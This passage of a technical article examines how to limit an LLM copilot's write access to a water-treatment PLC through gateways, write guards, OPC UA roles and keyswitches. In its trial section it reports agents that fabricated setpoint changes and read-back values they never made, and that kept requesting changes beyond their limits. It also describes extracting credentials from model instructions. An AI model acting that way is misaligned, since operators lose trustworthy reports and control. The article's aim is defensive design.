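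The attacker can still make the copilot tell the operator that the setpoint ought to be 0.1.

### Ways around the gateway

Ginter claims complete protection against online attacks from outside only where the gateway is the plant's sole online connection to external networks. A copilot's output can also get back into the plant without a network.

The simplest way for a copilot's advice to get past a one-way gateway and into the control system is for an operator to retype it. This is how an advisory-only copilot is supposed to work, and the gateway cannot filter out bad advice. Protection against bad advice then depends on whether the operator checks it and on the limits in the PLC's program. At least an operator can enter only a few numbers at a time, each short enough to read.

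An engineering file carries far more. Suppose the copilot edits the PLC project in the office, and an engineer brings the file into the plant on a USB stick. The file might contain thousands of lines, including an unrequested change to the trim ceiling, and the stick might carry malware. CISA calls removable media a significant route for attack and recommends strict authorisation, regular audits and digital signature checks. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the file after it was signed, but someone still has to compare the new project with the old one before downloading it.

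Remote support needs a two-way connection. If the PLC's supplier logs in to fix a fault, anything on the supplier's laptop may be able to reach the plant, including a copilot the plant's owner doesn't know about. NCSC recommends routing such sessions through an intermediary in the buffer and opening access only when someone needs it. CISA also recommends recording sessions and requiring a second proof of identity. A two-hour session each month exposes the plant for about 0.3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who controls the supplier's laptop can wait for the session to start.

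A copilot on the engineering workstation is already inside the plant, so a gateway that blocks traffic from outside doesn't restrict it. If its model runs in the cloud, as with Siemens' Eigen, the gateway would stop it from working because the model's replies couldn't get in. The owner would face pressure to open a two-way connection from the most sensitive computer on the site. It is safer to run the copilot on a separate office workstation with no route to the PLC, and to treat its project files like any others from outside. CISA suggests asking vendors whether their AI can run on site or without continuous internet access, but a local copilot on the plant's workstation would still need software limits on what it could download to the PLC.

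A gateway can also be bypassed if someone later adds another connection to the control network. A pump supplier might install a mobile modem for diagnostics, or a technician might connect one laptop to both networks. NCSC notes that an unsecured radio link may not appear on network diagrams, and that supplied products can contain undocumented devices. The gateway keeps working normally in these cases, so its status lights don't show the problem.

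Owners therefore have to look for new paths into the control network. At the water works, an engineer could put a spare computer on that network and try to reach it from the copilot's server. This tests the route without disturbing the PLC. The test would miss a modem connected to one machine, so someone should also walk the site with an equipment list. Both checks are worth repeating after any network change or supplier visit.

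### Costs, and plants that want both directions

Story and den Besten report that some commercial data diodes cost more than $100,000, although suitable parts cost under $100. The price difference suggests that owners pay mainly for software, support and assurance. Story and den Besten also found that use remained concentrated in nuclear power and in government networks for classified information. In 2013 Ginter listed water works and refineries among the users, but this list came from a manufacturer and doesn't show how common the gateways are.

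Regulation can offset the cost. Ginter reported that a proposed version of North America's power-grid security rules would exempt some sites from 37 of 103 requirements if they had no two-way connection to the outside. The example water works would not benefit, because the rules apply to power companies.

The delay of a minute and a half hardly matters for chlorine. Losing the inbound route matters more, because nobody can adjust the dose from home, software updates have to enter by another route, and someone has to type in even a recommendation that the operator has approved.

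Some plants send data out through a one-way gateway and rely on people to relay instructions back. Ginter describes a system that sends live images of a plant screen to an outside expert, who advises by telephone while someone on site makes the changes.

Some vendors add a separate inbound route. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* pairs the company's gateways with a separate remote-access product. OPSWAT sells a "bilateral" option that lets replies from historians and databases back through. That may suit a plant whose database software requires replies, but the owner should ask what data can return and what prevents a reply from carrying anything else.

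Installing a second diode pointing inwards allows writes but may not preserve physical protection. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" if software on the plant side has to process the untrusted messages, because an attacker can target flaws in that software. The two one-way links then amount to a two-way connection. NCSC prefers a cross-domain solution, a set of controls built for one specific data flow, in which hardware at least checks the structure of incoming messages.

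For the water works, such a message could be one name from a fixed list and one number, such as "residual setpoint, 1.1". The hardware would reject a program file or a paragraph of text, but it would accept "residual setpoint, 0.1" because that message has the right structure. The plant would still need a write guard to check the value.

Keeping the two routes separate also helps during an attack. NCSC suggests a plant can cut its other outside connections while leaving a data diode running to send out readings. The water works could then disconnect the inbound route while the copilot kept analysing the chlorine data and operators entered any changes themselves.

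## Giving a copilot write tools and limiting the setpoints it can change

A write guard determines whether a requested setpoint is acceptable. It is fixed software outside the model that checks every write request against limits and refuses those outside them. Suppose the water works has now added the automatic low-chlorine protection it needed before giving its copilot write access. It wants the copilot to be able to change only the residual setpoint.

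### One write, from sentence to valve

The setpoint is 1.00 mg/L, and the operator on shift types, "Chlorine is low at the far end of town, so raise it slightly."

1. The application sends this sentence to the model along with the list of tools. The model picks "set_residual" and supplies one argument, 1.05.
2. The application passes the tool call to an MCP server, the program that holds the code behind each tool. The MCP server looks up the PLC's network address, the identifier of the setpoint variable and its data type.
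3. The write guard compares the request with its limits and lets it through.
4. The MCP server sends a write request to the OPC UA server, which often runs on the PLC itself. The OPC UA server checks whether the account that opened the connection may write this variable.
5. The PLC stores 1.05. The trim rises to about 1.04, and the valve opens until it passes 725 grams of chlorine an hour instead of 700.
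6. The guard reads the setpoint back from the PLC and returns the result to the model, which writes a reply to the operator.

The model influences the plant only in the first step. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated factory built on this principle. Only the MCP server had the machines' addresses, and the model received just each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Engineers could therefore replace a machine without changing anything on the model's side.

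Narrower tools limit what the model can change. "set_residual" takes a number and can change only one value. A general tool such as "write_variable" also takes the variable's identifier, so the model could write the same 1.05 to the base dose. The commercial MCP products need checking for this too, because one general write tool can change any writable value on the PLC.

Köhle and colleagues also changed the tool list as the factory's state changed. The inspection tool, for instance, wasn't listed until the product was inside the inspection module. The water works could likewise remove "set_residual" from the list while a technician works on the analyser. The guard should also reject calls to it during that time, because a model can still output a call to a tool that is no longer on its list.

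### What an OPC UA server can refuse

Every variable on an OPC UA server has an access level, a set of flags that show whether clients can read the current value, write it or read its history. Engineers at the water works would make the measured residual read-only, since clients don't need to overwrite a measurement. The setpoint and the base dose have to be writable because operators change both through the supervisory system, but the access level alone can't be used to allow writes from operators and block them from a copilot.

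Roles can limit which variables each client may write. A client opens a session with the server and identifies itself, for example with a password or a digital certificate. The server gives the session one or more roles, and each variable can have different permissions for each role. The OPC UA standard suggests some roles, such as Observer for reading data and Operator for also writing some live values. The water works could add a Copilot role that can read all the chlorine data but write only the residual setpoint. The PLC would then reject a request to change the base dose, even if all the software above it had let the request through.

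Controllers differ in how far they can limit which setpoints an account can change. An engineer should therefore log in to a spare PLC with the copilot's account, try to write the base dose and confirm that the attempt fails.

These permissions control who may write a variable but don't check whether the new value is sensible. Some servers also reject values outside a fixed range, but neither the permissions nor the range limit tracks how far the setpoint has moved since yesterday.

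An OPC UA server can offer methods, which are functions that engineers write and clients call. The water works could offer a method called "RequestResidual", whose code in the PLC would check a requested setpoint against its limits before storing it. The Copilot role would have permission to call the method but not to write the variable. No program in the office could bypass this check, although changing a limit might then require a download to the PLC.

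The server checks only whether the caller may call a method, so the owner has to know what the method's code does. A method called "PrepareForStorm" could write six values. An ordinary variable can also work like a method. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, connected a language model to a spray-coating machine whose PLC has a single text variable for actions. Writing "Apply Coating" to it makes a robot arm start coating, and a client with permission to write that variable can start any sequence the PLC recognises.

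### How a shared account defeats the permissions

Developers often give the MCP server one service account for all users, so the OPC UA server applies that account's permissions to every request, whoever typed it. Suppose a trainee's login at the control screen can only view values, while the shift operator's can change setpoints. The service account needs permission to change setpoints, or the operator's requests would fail. The trainee can therefore ask the copilot for a change that the control screen would refuse, even though the server's permissions work as the engineers configured them.

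The water works should also store the PLC's password where only the guard can use it. Hofmann and colleagues instead put the machines' addresses, and any login details a machine needs, into the model's instructions. Anyone who gets the model to repeat those instructions could then log in to the PLC from another program and bypass the guard.

If the copilot writes through the operator's account, the guard also can't identify whether a person or the copilot made the last change. It needs this information to avoid interfering with the operator.

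Each write should require two permissions, one for the copilot and one for the person using it. The copilot gets its own account, which can write only the residual setpoint. The application also sends the logged-in person's name to the MCP server, which checks that this person may change setpoints before it uses the copilot's account. The name has to come from the login system rather than the model, because a trainee could type "I am the shift supervisor" and the model might pass that on.

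### Two prototypes, tested from opposite ends

Hofmann and colleagues gave their models three general tools. One reads a variable, one writes a new value, and one adjusts a value by an amount or a percentage so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. They connected the tools to a Siemens PLC with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Each of five models received the same 50 commands, which changed between one and four variables at a time. The models carried out 45 to 49 of them correctly, and the full GPT-5 did no better than its two smaller versions.

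Fifteen of the 250 commands went wrong, most often because a model dropped a minus sign. For example, GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 when told to reduce it by 10. In three cases a model ran a tool twice, so one increase of 20 became 40. GPT-5 nano treated "Drop motorspeed 5" as an order to set the speed to 5. The 15 also include a case in which a model asked for confirmation before acting, which the test counted as a failure but many plant owners would prefer.

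Repeated calls and sign errors are reasons to prefer the write tool over the adjust tool for the chlorine setpoint. If the setpoint is 1.00 and the model runs "write 1.05" twice, the result is still 1.05, but running "raise by 0.05" twice gives 1.10. A sign error in an adjustment is harder to catch, because 0.95 and 1.05 are both reasonable setpoints. The application can calculate the new setpoint and display "1.00 to 0.95" before changing it, so that an operator who asked for more chlorine can see the mistake.

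*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of MCP servers, which carry out tool calls using industrial communication standards. It tests the servers for three standards: OPC UA; Modbus, which reads and writes numbered memory cells called registers; and MQTT, which passes messages through a central broker. In the tests, a script rather than a model sent fixed sequences of calls to mock devices, which are programs on the same computer that imitate plant equipment.

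The test included 870 runs and 2,820 tool calls. All 480 ordinary runs succeeded. Another 210 runs included deliberate mistakes, such as writing text to a numeric variable, and the software returned a clear error every time. Writing a valve position over OPC UA and reading it back typically took 6 milliseconds, so in a real plant the network and the model would probably account for most of the delay.

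The other 180 runs tested heavy load and interruptions. When the script restarted the MQTT broker mid-task, the MQTT server failed to reconnect within one second in all ten attempts, but did reconnect when given three seconds. During such a gap, a copilot may have no confirmation that its last write arrived, so it should read the setpoint before trying again.

IndustriConnect has switches that block writes, such as the setting MODBUS_WRITES_ENABLED. Each switch applies to a whole server, so an owner who turned writes on for the residual setpoint would also turn them on for every other writable register. The only numerical limit in the test was the range of a register, 0 to 65,535. The Modbus server rejected 70,000 because it is outside that range. If the PLC stored the residual setpoint in hundredths of a milligram per liter, the same check would accept 65,535, or about 655 mg/L.

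Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that the software has no authorisation for individual users and no audit log. Every call runs with the full rights of the server program. They recommend adding both features before production use, along with human approval for safety-critical writes and encrypted connections that verify each side's identity. They left OPC UA methods out of the test because their mock device didn't yet run them reliably.

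IndustriConnect would have carried out most of the wrong calls in the study by Hofmann and colleagues, because a speed increase of 10 is as valid a number as a decrease of 10. Neither study tested a limit based on what the process can tolerate.

### The write guard's checks

Joo and Kim put such limits between their agents and a real plant. The water works can use the same checks in nearly the same order, with its own numbers:

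1. **Allowed tag.** A tag is the name of a value in the control system. The list contains one, the residual setpoint.
2. **Range.** The new value must lie between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L.
3. **Recent human action.** If a person has changed the setpoint in the past two hours, the guard refuses, so that the copilot can't undo what an operator has just done.
4. **Step size.** One write can move the setpoint by at most 0.05 mg/L.
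5. **Cumulative change.** The copilot's writes can add up to at most 0.10 mg/L in any 24 hours.
6. **Waiting time.** At least 30 minutes must pass between writes, which gives the analyser and the trim time to respond.
7. **Read-back.** After writing, the guard reads the setpoint from the PLC and compares it with the value it sent.

The guard runs the first six checks before the write and stops at the first one that fails. The table covers a morning and afternoon at the water works, starting with a setpoint nobody has changed for days.

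| Time | Copilot's request | Setpoint at that time | Guard's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Base dose of 1.6 | 1.00 | No: tag not on the list |
| 08:01 | Setpoint of 1.30 | 1.00 | No: above 1.2 |
| 08:02 | Setpoint of 1.10 | 1.00 | No: step of 0.10 |
| 08:03 | Setpoint of 1.05 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 08:10 | Setpoint of 1.10 | 1.05 | No: 7 minutes since the last write |
| 08:33 | Setpoint of 1.10 | 1.05 | Yes |
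| 09:10 | Setpoint of 1.15 | 1.10 | No: 0.15 within 24 hours |
| 14:20 | Setpoint of 1.05 | 1.00, set by the operator at 14:00 | No: a person changed it 20 minutes ago |

At 08:02 the guard refuses a setpoint of 1.10, but the copilot reaches that value half an hour later in two permitted steps. Clear refusals help a copilot work within its limits, but they also show it where those limits are. The limits therefore have to be acceptable even if the copilot knows all of them and goes as far as they allow.

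Suppose it does, and the operator changes nothing. The setpoint rises to 1.05 at the start and to 1.10 after half an hour, which uses up the allowance. After 24 hours the first step drops out of the count, and the setpoint can go to 1.15. Half an hour later it reaches 1.20. All four writes pass every check, and in 24.5 hours the setpoint has moved from the middle of its range to the top.

At 1.2 mg/L, the chlorine level is still well below the high alarm at 1.5. The same four steps downwards are more serious, because a setpoint of 0.8 can leave the farthest streets with almost no chlorine without setting off the low alarm. The works could set the lower limit at 1.0 so that the copilot cannot lower the setpoint below its normal level. It could also limit how far the copilot can move the setpoint in total from the last value a person approved. With a limit of 0.10, the setpoint would stop at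 1.10 or 0.90 until someone approved the new value.

The wording "in any 24 hours" also matters. If the guard reset its count at midnight, the copilot could write at 23:00, 23:30, 00:00 and 00:30, and the setpoint would reach 1.20 in an hour and a half.

If engineers limit how much the copilot can change a setpoint each day, they have to decide how to count the changes. If an increase of 0.05 and a decrease of 0.05 cancel out, the copilot can move the setpoint up and down all day. If both count in full, a copilot that has used up the limit by mistakenly raising the setpoint can't lower it again until the next day. A reasonable compromise is to count every step except those that move the setpoint back towards the last value a person approved.

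Small programming errors can make a guard accept an invalid value or refuse a permitted one. Computers can store the value "not a number", for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A guard that refuses values below 0.8 or above 1.2 would therefore let it through, while a guard that accepts only values between 0.8 and 1.2 would refuse it. Rounding can make a guard refuse a permitted step. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 1.05 minus 1.00 comes out very slightly above 0.05, so a guard with a step limit of 0.05 may refuse that change unless it counts in whole hundredths.

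The guard must also handle one request at a time. Otherwise two copilots could both read a setpoint of 1.00, one could write 1.05 and the other could then write 0.95, and the setpoint would drop by 0.10 in one step. The guard must save its history to disk too, because a restart that erased the last day's writes would reset the copilot's allowance.

Read-back confirms only that the PLC has stored the number. Köhle and colleagues simulated a factory with faults that made a method report success although nothing had happened. In one, a conveyor reported moving a plate that was still in its old place. A central agent that directed the others recognized this and found another route in all ten runs. A single agent in charge of every machine completed the order in only four of ten runs.

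An owner can't rely on the model to detect such a fault. After each write at the waterworks, the guard should check that the chlorine feed has risen or fallen as expected. If it hasn't, the guard should block further writes and call the operator.

### A trial on a running plant

The best evidence about write guards comes from Joo and Kim's trial on the plant that supplies dry air to their test chamber. Several research groups use the plant daily, and a PLC controls its commercial dryer, chiller and air handler.

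Joo and Kim set the agents two tasks. In the first, an agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, a measure of its moisture, to between −24 and −21 °C. It could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3 and 7 per cent. In the second, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3, and could change only the supply air temperature setpoint, between 15 and 21 °C. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal, but the agents had to learn from the guard's refusals which setpoint they could change and what its limits were.

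Every ten minutes, a script prompted the agent to continue. The script ended a run early after five refusals in a row, and it restored the original setpoint at the end. Most of the runs Joo and Kim describe used GLM-5.2, a large model whose developer lets others run it on their own computers. Some of the dew-point runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Result | Dew-point task | Temperature task | Total |
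|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Runs that reached the band | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Time from first accepted command to band | 15–21 minutes | 57–65 minutes | |

Both failures happened on weekdays when other users' experiments had left the chamber warmer than usual. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours. In the other, the script stopped the run after 41 minutes because the agent kept asking for changes beyond its cumulative limit. Joo and Kim say neither run shows whether the target was achievable.

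The guard received 61 commands and refused 25 of them:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

Eleven of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint tried to change the chilled water setpoint. The plant's written knowledge includes advice to adjust the chilled water together with the supply air, so the agents had a reason to try. An agent that understands a plant well will try to use everything connected to its goal, so good information about the plant can make it request more changes. The refusal rate of 41 per cent probably overstates how often a copilot would be refused if it knew its limits from the start.

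The nine refusals under the cumulative limit show how a limit can conflict with a goal. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree the supply air warms. The guard allowed a total change of 3 °C, enough to warm the chamber by about half a degree. That was within the target band but short of the 0.6 °C the agent was told to achieve, so it had a reason to keep requesting increases. An owner should check that the copilot can do its job within the limits, because otherwise it will keep requesting changes that the guard refuses.

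During the runs, every setpoint change went through the guard. In at least four of the 14 runs, however, an agent reported setpoint changes that it had never made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. Twice it detected that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant.

Joo and Kim also had two language models check the agents' factual claims against the tool results. Between 24 and 68 per cent of GLM-5.2's claims in a run were unsupported, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's values in every turn. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two checkers, but the other, from a different company, gave very similar figures for each run.

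A guard checks only the writes that the copilot sends, so it can't catch the copilot reporting a write it never made. At the water works, an operator who asked for more chlorine could read "Setpoint raised to 1.05, confirmed" while the setpoint was still 1.00. The screen should take the setpoint from the PLC and the confirmation from the guard, and the plant's record of the change should also come from the guard.

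With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 98 per cent, even if the runs were independent samples of normal operation. Joo and Kim found that two ways of giving the agents information about the plant worked equally well, but they didn't compare the agents with an operator or a simple programmed rule. Such a rule might have managed the dew-point task, where moving one setpoint by one percentage point could be enough.

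The plant's chamber also takes hours to respond fully, so a wrong setpoint would have had little effect before someone could reverse it. Each agent could change only one setpoint per run. The results therefore don't carry over to a fast process, such as pressure in a small vessel, or to a copilot that changes several setpoints at once. Nobody else changed a setpoint during the runs, so the check for recent human action had no writes to refuse, and the guard recorded no refusals for writing too soon. The trial tested the list of allowed tags and the cumulative limit fairly well, but it barely tested the other checks.

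### When the sensor is wrong

All these limits depend on correct measurements. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reports that RISE, Sweden's state research institute, tested AI agents on a simulated sawmill in which a moisture sensor slowly drifted from the true value. The agents monitored a timber-drying kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. None of the models found the faulty sensor, and its wrong readings led to damaged timber without any alarm sounding.

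The test shows that limits on an agent's actions don't protect against a bad reading that both the agent and the alarms rely on. Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so the test can't show how often agents miss such faults.

The same can happen at the water works. Suppose the analyser drifts until it reads 0.3 mg/L too high. The PLC keeps the reading at 1.0, so the true residual falls to 0.7. The copilot receives a steady residual reading and a valve flow that has dropped from 700 to 550 grams an hour, and it could easily attribute the drop to a cleaner river. If it then lowers the setpoint to 0.8 in four permitted steps, the true residual falls to 0.5 while the screen shows 0.8. The low alarm does not sound because it uses the same analyser. The new protection against low chlorine would fail in the same way unless it has its own analyser.

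As a partial remedy, RISE is working on giving agents descriptions of what each sensor measures, where it is, its unit and which values are plausible there. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a timber kiln but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, a page from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funds it. Joo and Kim gave their agents similar information, including each sensor's known faults. Notes on known faults can alert a copilot to a sensor that someone already distrusts, but not to a new fault.

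A fixed calculation can catch some of these faults. Dividing the chlorine feed by the water flow gives the dose, and subtracting the measured residual from the dose gives the amount the water appears to consume. With the drifting analyser, the dose is 1.1 mg/L and the reading is 1.0, so the water appears to consume only 0.1 mg/L, although this river's water normally consumes 0.4 or more. The guard could refuse all writes and warn the operator whenever the apparent consumption falls below 0.2 mg/L.

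Drift in the other direction is harder to detect. An analyser that reads 0.3 mg/L too low makes the PLC add more chlorine, and the water then appears to consume 0.7 mg/L, as it would if rain had made the river dirtier. The operator would need a second analyser or a hand-tested sample to tell the two causes apart.

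## Protecting controller programs with keyswitches and access levels

The write guard at the water works checks requests to change one setpoint. It does not control a copilot on the engineering workstation, which might be able to replace the PLC's whole program, including the limits on the trim. To prevent that, owners rely on protections in the controller, usually a physical switch or a password.

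### Downloads and online edits

According to Rockwell Automation's *Controller Operation Modes*, a Logix controller accepts a download only in Program or Remote Program mode. In both modes, it stops running its tasks and sets each output to a state that engineers chose beforehand. Rockwell warns that this can be dangerous because equipment may move or stop when the program stops.

*Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, by the industrial security company Dragos, lists the possible output states as on, off or hold. At the water works, a closed chlorine valve would let undosed water through, and a valve held in position would leave the dose uncorrected, as in manual mode.

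An online edit changes part of the program while the controller keeps running. Dosing continues, but the new logic acts on the process immediately, so a mistake in the trim calculation could move the valve within one cycle.

A copilot could reach either function through an engineer's open session. An engineer might log in to Logix Designer, the programming software for these controllers, to watch the trim, and leave it connected over lunch. Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for Use Control* explains that Logix Designer applies the permissions of the person who logged in and then handles all communication with the controller. If a copilot can operate Logix Designer, the controller can't distinguish the copilot's download from the engineer's. The owner can specify who may download projects or change modes, but this doesn't help when the copilot is working in the session of someone allowed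 to do both.

Siemens controllers have the same weakness. According to Siemens, entering the password gives full access to the controller, so after an engineer enters it, any program that can operate TIA Portal, such as *TiaCommander*, may have that access too. Engineers should therefore disconnect from the PLC before they let a copilot work on the project.

### What each position and level blocks

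Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* describes three positions for the switch on a Logix controller. In RUN, the controller runs its program and blocks downloads, online edits, firmware updates and mode changes from software. In PROG, the program stops and engineers can replace it, but they can't restart it from software. In REM, short for remote, engineers set the mode through software.

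With the keyswitch in REM, software can download a project to the controller with nobody at the cabinet. Rockwell says a controller can't accept downloads in Remote Run mode, but software can switch it to Remote Program, download the project and switch it back.

RUN also protects the settings of connected devices. Rockwell Automation's *Failed to reconfigure the module* explains that nobody can reconfigure a module while the switch is in RUN. At the water works, this could stop a copilot from changing how the input module converts the analyser's signal. Such a change might make a residual of 0.7 mg/L appear as 1.0.

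The Siemens S7-1500 has access levels instead, each of which determines what someone can do without the password. The table lists four, and fail-safe models have a fifth. "HMI" (human-machine interface) means an operator screen.

| Setting | Program change | Mode change by software | Firmware update | Value write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logix RUN | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Not among the blocked functions |
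| Logix REM | Online edits allowed; downloads allowed once software changes the mode | Allowed | Allowed | Not among the blocked functions |
| Logix PROG | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Not among the blocked functions, but the program isn't running |
| S7-1500 full access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| S7-1500 read access | Blocked | Apparently allowed | Apparently blocked | Allowed from operator screens |
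| S7-1500 HMI access | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed from operator screens |
| S7-1500 no access | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked from operator screens |

The last access level is the safest, but it also shuts out the operators, so a plant with operator screens will probably use HMI access. iba AG's *Note the following when using the S7-Xplorer module*, a manual for data-recording software, describes assigning roles to an "anonymous" user. An engineer reviewing such a controller should check that user's rights, because they apply to anyone who connects without logging in.

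### Value writes with the switch in RUN

Software can almost certainly still change a controller's setpoints when the keyswitch is in RUN, though owners may assume the controller is then read-only. Rockwell Automation doesn't state this outright, but its list of blocked functions doesn't include value writes, and its *Change tag values at runtime* describes operators changing values from their screens without mentioning the switch. Rockwell also recommends RUN for normal operation, and few plants could follow that advice if RUN stopped operators from changing setpoints.

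According to *Access protection example*, part of a Siemens guide to its controllers, users at the HMI access level can read and write values from an operator device but cannot run test functions that write values. A copilot in TIA Portal would therefore need the password to change a value with one of these functions, while a copilot connected like an operator screen could write values without it.

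The same keyswitch position can have different effects on different makes of controller. Dragos reports that a Triconex safety controller in RUN rejects external writes to its variables unless its program allows them. Its REMOTE position allows writes to variables but not program downloads, so it protects the program better than REM does on a Logix controller. An owner with several makes should test each one by putting a spare controller in RUN and trying to write a setpoint from the copilot's account.

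Rockwell Automation's *Develop Secure Applications* states that a controller accepts any value that fits the data type and leaves range checks to the user's program. With the switch in RUN, the PLC could accept a base dose of 14 mg/L as well as one of 1.4. If engineers have stored the trim ceiling as a value that other software can write, a copilot could effectively remove the limit by raising it from 1.5 to 15, without editing the program.

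### Protecting individual values

Logix controllers have two settings that can close this gap. Rockwell Automation's *About external access to public and private data* describes the first, External Access. Engineers set it for each tag to let outside software and devices read and write the tag, only read it, or do neither. Rockwell Automation's *About OPC UA access to individual tags* describes the second, which offers the same choices for OPC UA clients.

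Having two settings lets engineers treat the operators and the copilot differently. Suppose the PLC at the water works is a Logix controller, the supervisory system uses Rockwell's own communication software, and the copilot's write guard connects through OPC UA. Engineers could choose these settings:

| Tag | External Access | OPC UA Access | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured residual | Read Only | Read Only | Nobody can overwrite the measurement from outside |
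| Residual setpoint | Read/Write | Read/Write | Operators and the guard can change it |
| Base dose | Read/Write | Read Only | Operators can change it, but the guard can't |
| Trim ceiling | Read Only | Read Only | A change requires the programming software |

The table works only if the copilot can't use the supervisory system's connection, which carries the operators' permissions.

Neither setting stops the PLC's own program from changing a value. Rockwell's Constant attribute does, and engineers could apply it to the trim ceiling so that a faulty line of code can't raise that limit.

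TIA Portal also lets engineers stop OPC UA clients from writing to a data block or to individual values in it. Engineers should check whether the same setting applies to operator screens, because if it does, removing the copilot's write access might also remove the operators' access.

Logix Designer has full access to every tag, regardless of the tag's External Access setting. A copilot that operates Logix Designer could therefore change the trim ceiling, and with the switch in REM it might also change the setting that protects the ceiling from other software. RUN should prevent changes to the setting, since the controller then refuses online edits. An owner needs both RUN and the tag settings, because RUN still allows writes to tag values, and software that can edit the project may be able to change the tag settings.

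### Triton, and a switch in the wrong position

In 2017 attackers loaded malware known as Triton or Trisis into a Triconex safety controller from Schneider Electric. According to Dragos, they worked from a compromised engineering workstation and succeeded because the controller's switch was in the program position. Dragos believes the attack would have failed if the switch had been in RUN.

Schneider Electric also blames the switch position, along with other mistakes by the plant, in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. Its account isn't independent confirmation, because it cites Dragos and Schneider had a reason to emphasise its customer's mistakes. But neither account depends on how the attackers reached the workstation. Once they controlled it, they could use its connection to the controller, as a copilot on that workstation might.

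The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded by advising plants with these controllers to remove and secure the key and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch was in the program position.

### Current advice and known weaknesses

In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and US Treasury advise owners to leave the switch in RUN. Owners should use the program or remote position only while updating the controller, then return the switch to RUN immediately. The July update adds that they should check the project before switching back, because RUN locks in whatever program the controller holds.

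The attackers in these cases connected to internet-exposed controllers with the manufacturers' standard programming software, including Logix Designer and TIA Portal. At one site they downloaded a project that kept the existing logic but added instructions to override the safe operating limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so operators received no warning. No copilot was involved, but one with access to an engineer's session would have the same software and could make the same kind of change by mistake.

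*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026) repeats the advice for water utilities and describes RUN as blocking changes to logic, configuration and firmware, but doesn't mention values. Utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks in which intruders changed controllers' network addresses and passwords. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure. The agencies don't give the position of the victims' switches, so these cases don't show whether RUN would have prevented the changes.

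Known flaws in authentication make the physical switch more important. In March, Rockwell Automation (2026) reminded customers of a 2021 flaw that can let software bypass the authentication check on Logix controllers. An attacker who exploits it may not need a password, but would still have to get past a switch set to RUN. In the same notice, Rockwell recommends keeping the switch in RUN and using encrypted connections that verify each side's identity.

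None of these three notices describes software overriding a physical switch in RUN. But Rockwell acknowledges in its guidance on use control that RUN doesn't prevent changes to the controller's security policy, and such a change can disrupt a running plant. A copilot should therefore never have an account that can change the policy.

### A copilot-drafted change at the water works

Suppose the copilot has drafted the rule that engineers wanted for storms. Under this rule, the PLC raises the base dose from 1.4 to 1.8 mg/L if the trim stays at its ceiling for 15 minutes. An engineer has approved the idea, and the draft is in an offline project file. The works can install the rule in six steps.

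1. **Compare.** The engineer copies the current program from the PLC and compares it with the draft. An old backup won't do, because someone may have edited the program since. Every difference should belong to the storm rule. If the trim ceiling has also changed, the draft goes back.
2. **Test offline.** The engineer loads the draft onto a spare PLC and simulates a storm in which the water consumes 1.7 mg/L of chlorine. The dose should rise to 2.7 mg/L and restore a residual of 1.0. The test should also cover a sudden end to the storm. If consumption falls back to 0.4 mg/L, the residual reaches 2.3 for at least ten minutes before the analyser registers it, compared with 1.7 under the old program. This is still below the shutdown at 3.0, but the operators need to decide whether they accept it.
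3. **Turn the key.** The operator waits until the storage tank can supply the town, then stops the flow through the works. The engineer closes the copilot, records the current setpoint and base dose, and turns the switch from RUN to REM. The PLC keeps running.
4. **Download.** From their own login, the engineer switches the PLC to Remote Program and sends the approved file. The program stops, but no water is passing the chlorine valve.
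5. **Verify.** With the PLC still in Remote Program, the engineer reads the program back and compares it with the approved file. It is best to do this from a second computer, since malware on the first could hide a change. The check should include reusable blocks of code, which attackers altered in the cases the agencies describe, and the input and output settings. The engineer also checks that the download hasn't reset the setpoint or base dose.
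6. **Turn the key back.** The engineer turns the switch to RUN, removes the key and confirms the mode on the operator's screen. The operator restarts the flow and watches the residual until the analyser has measured newly dosed water.

The last two steps are in that order because corrections are harder to make in RUN. Rockwell Automation's *Transition to Run mode behavior* also notes that when the switch moves from Remote to Run, device settings become read-only and any settings with unapplied edits revert to their old values.

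An online edit would avoid stopping the flow, but it needs the same comparison and offline test, and the operator should be ready to dose by hand if the new logic does not work correctly. For a rule that changes the base dose, stopping the flow for a few minutes is probably better, because the engineer can verify the program before it treats any water.

### How the protection fails

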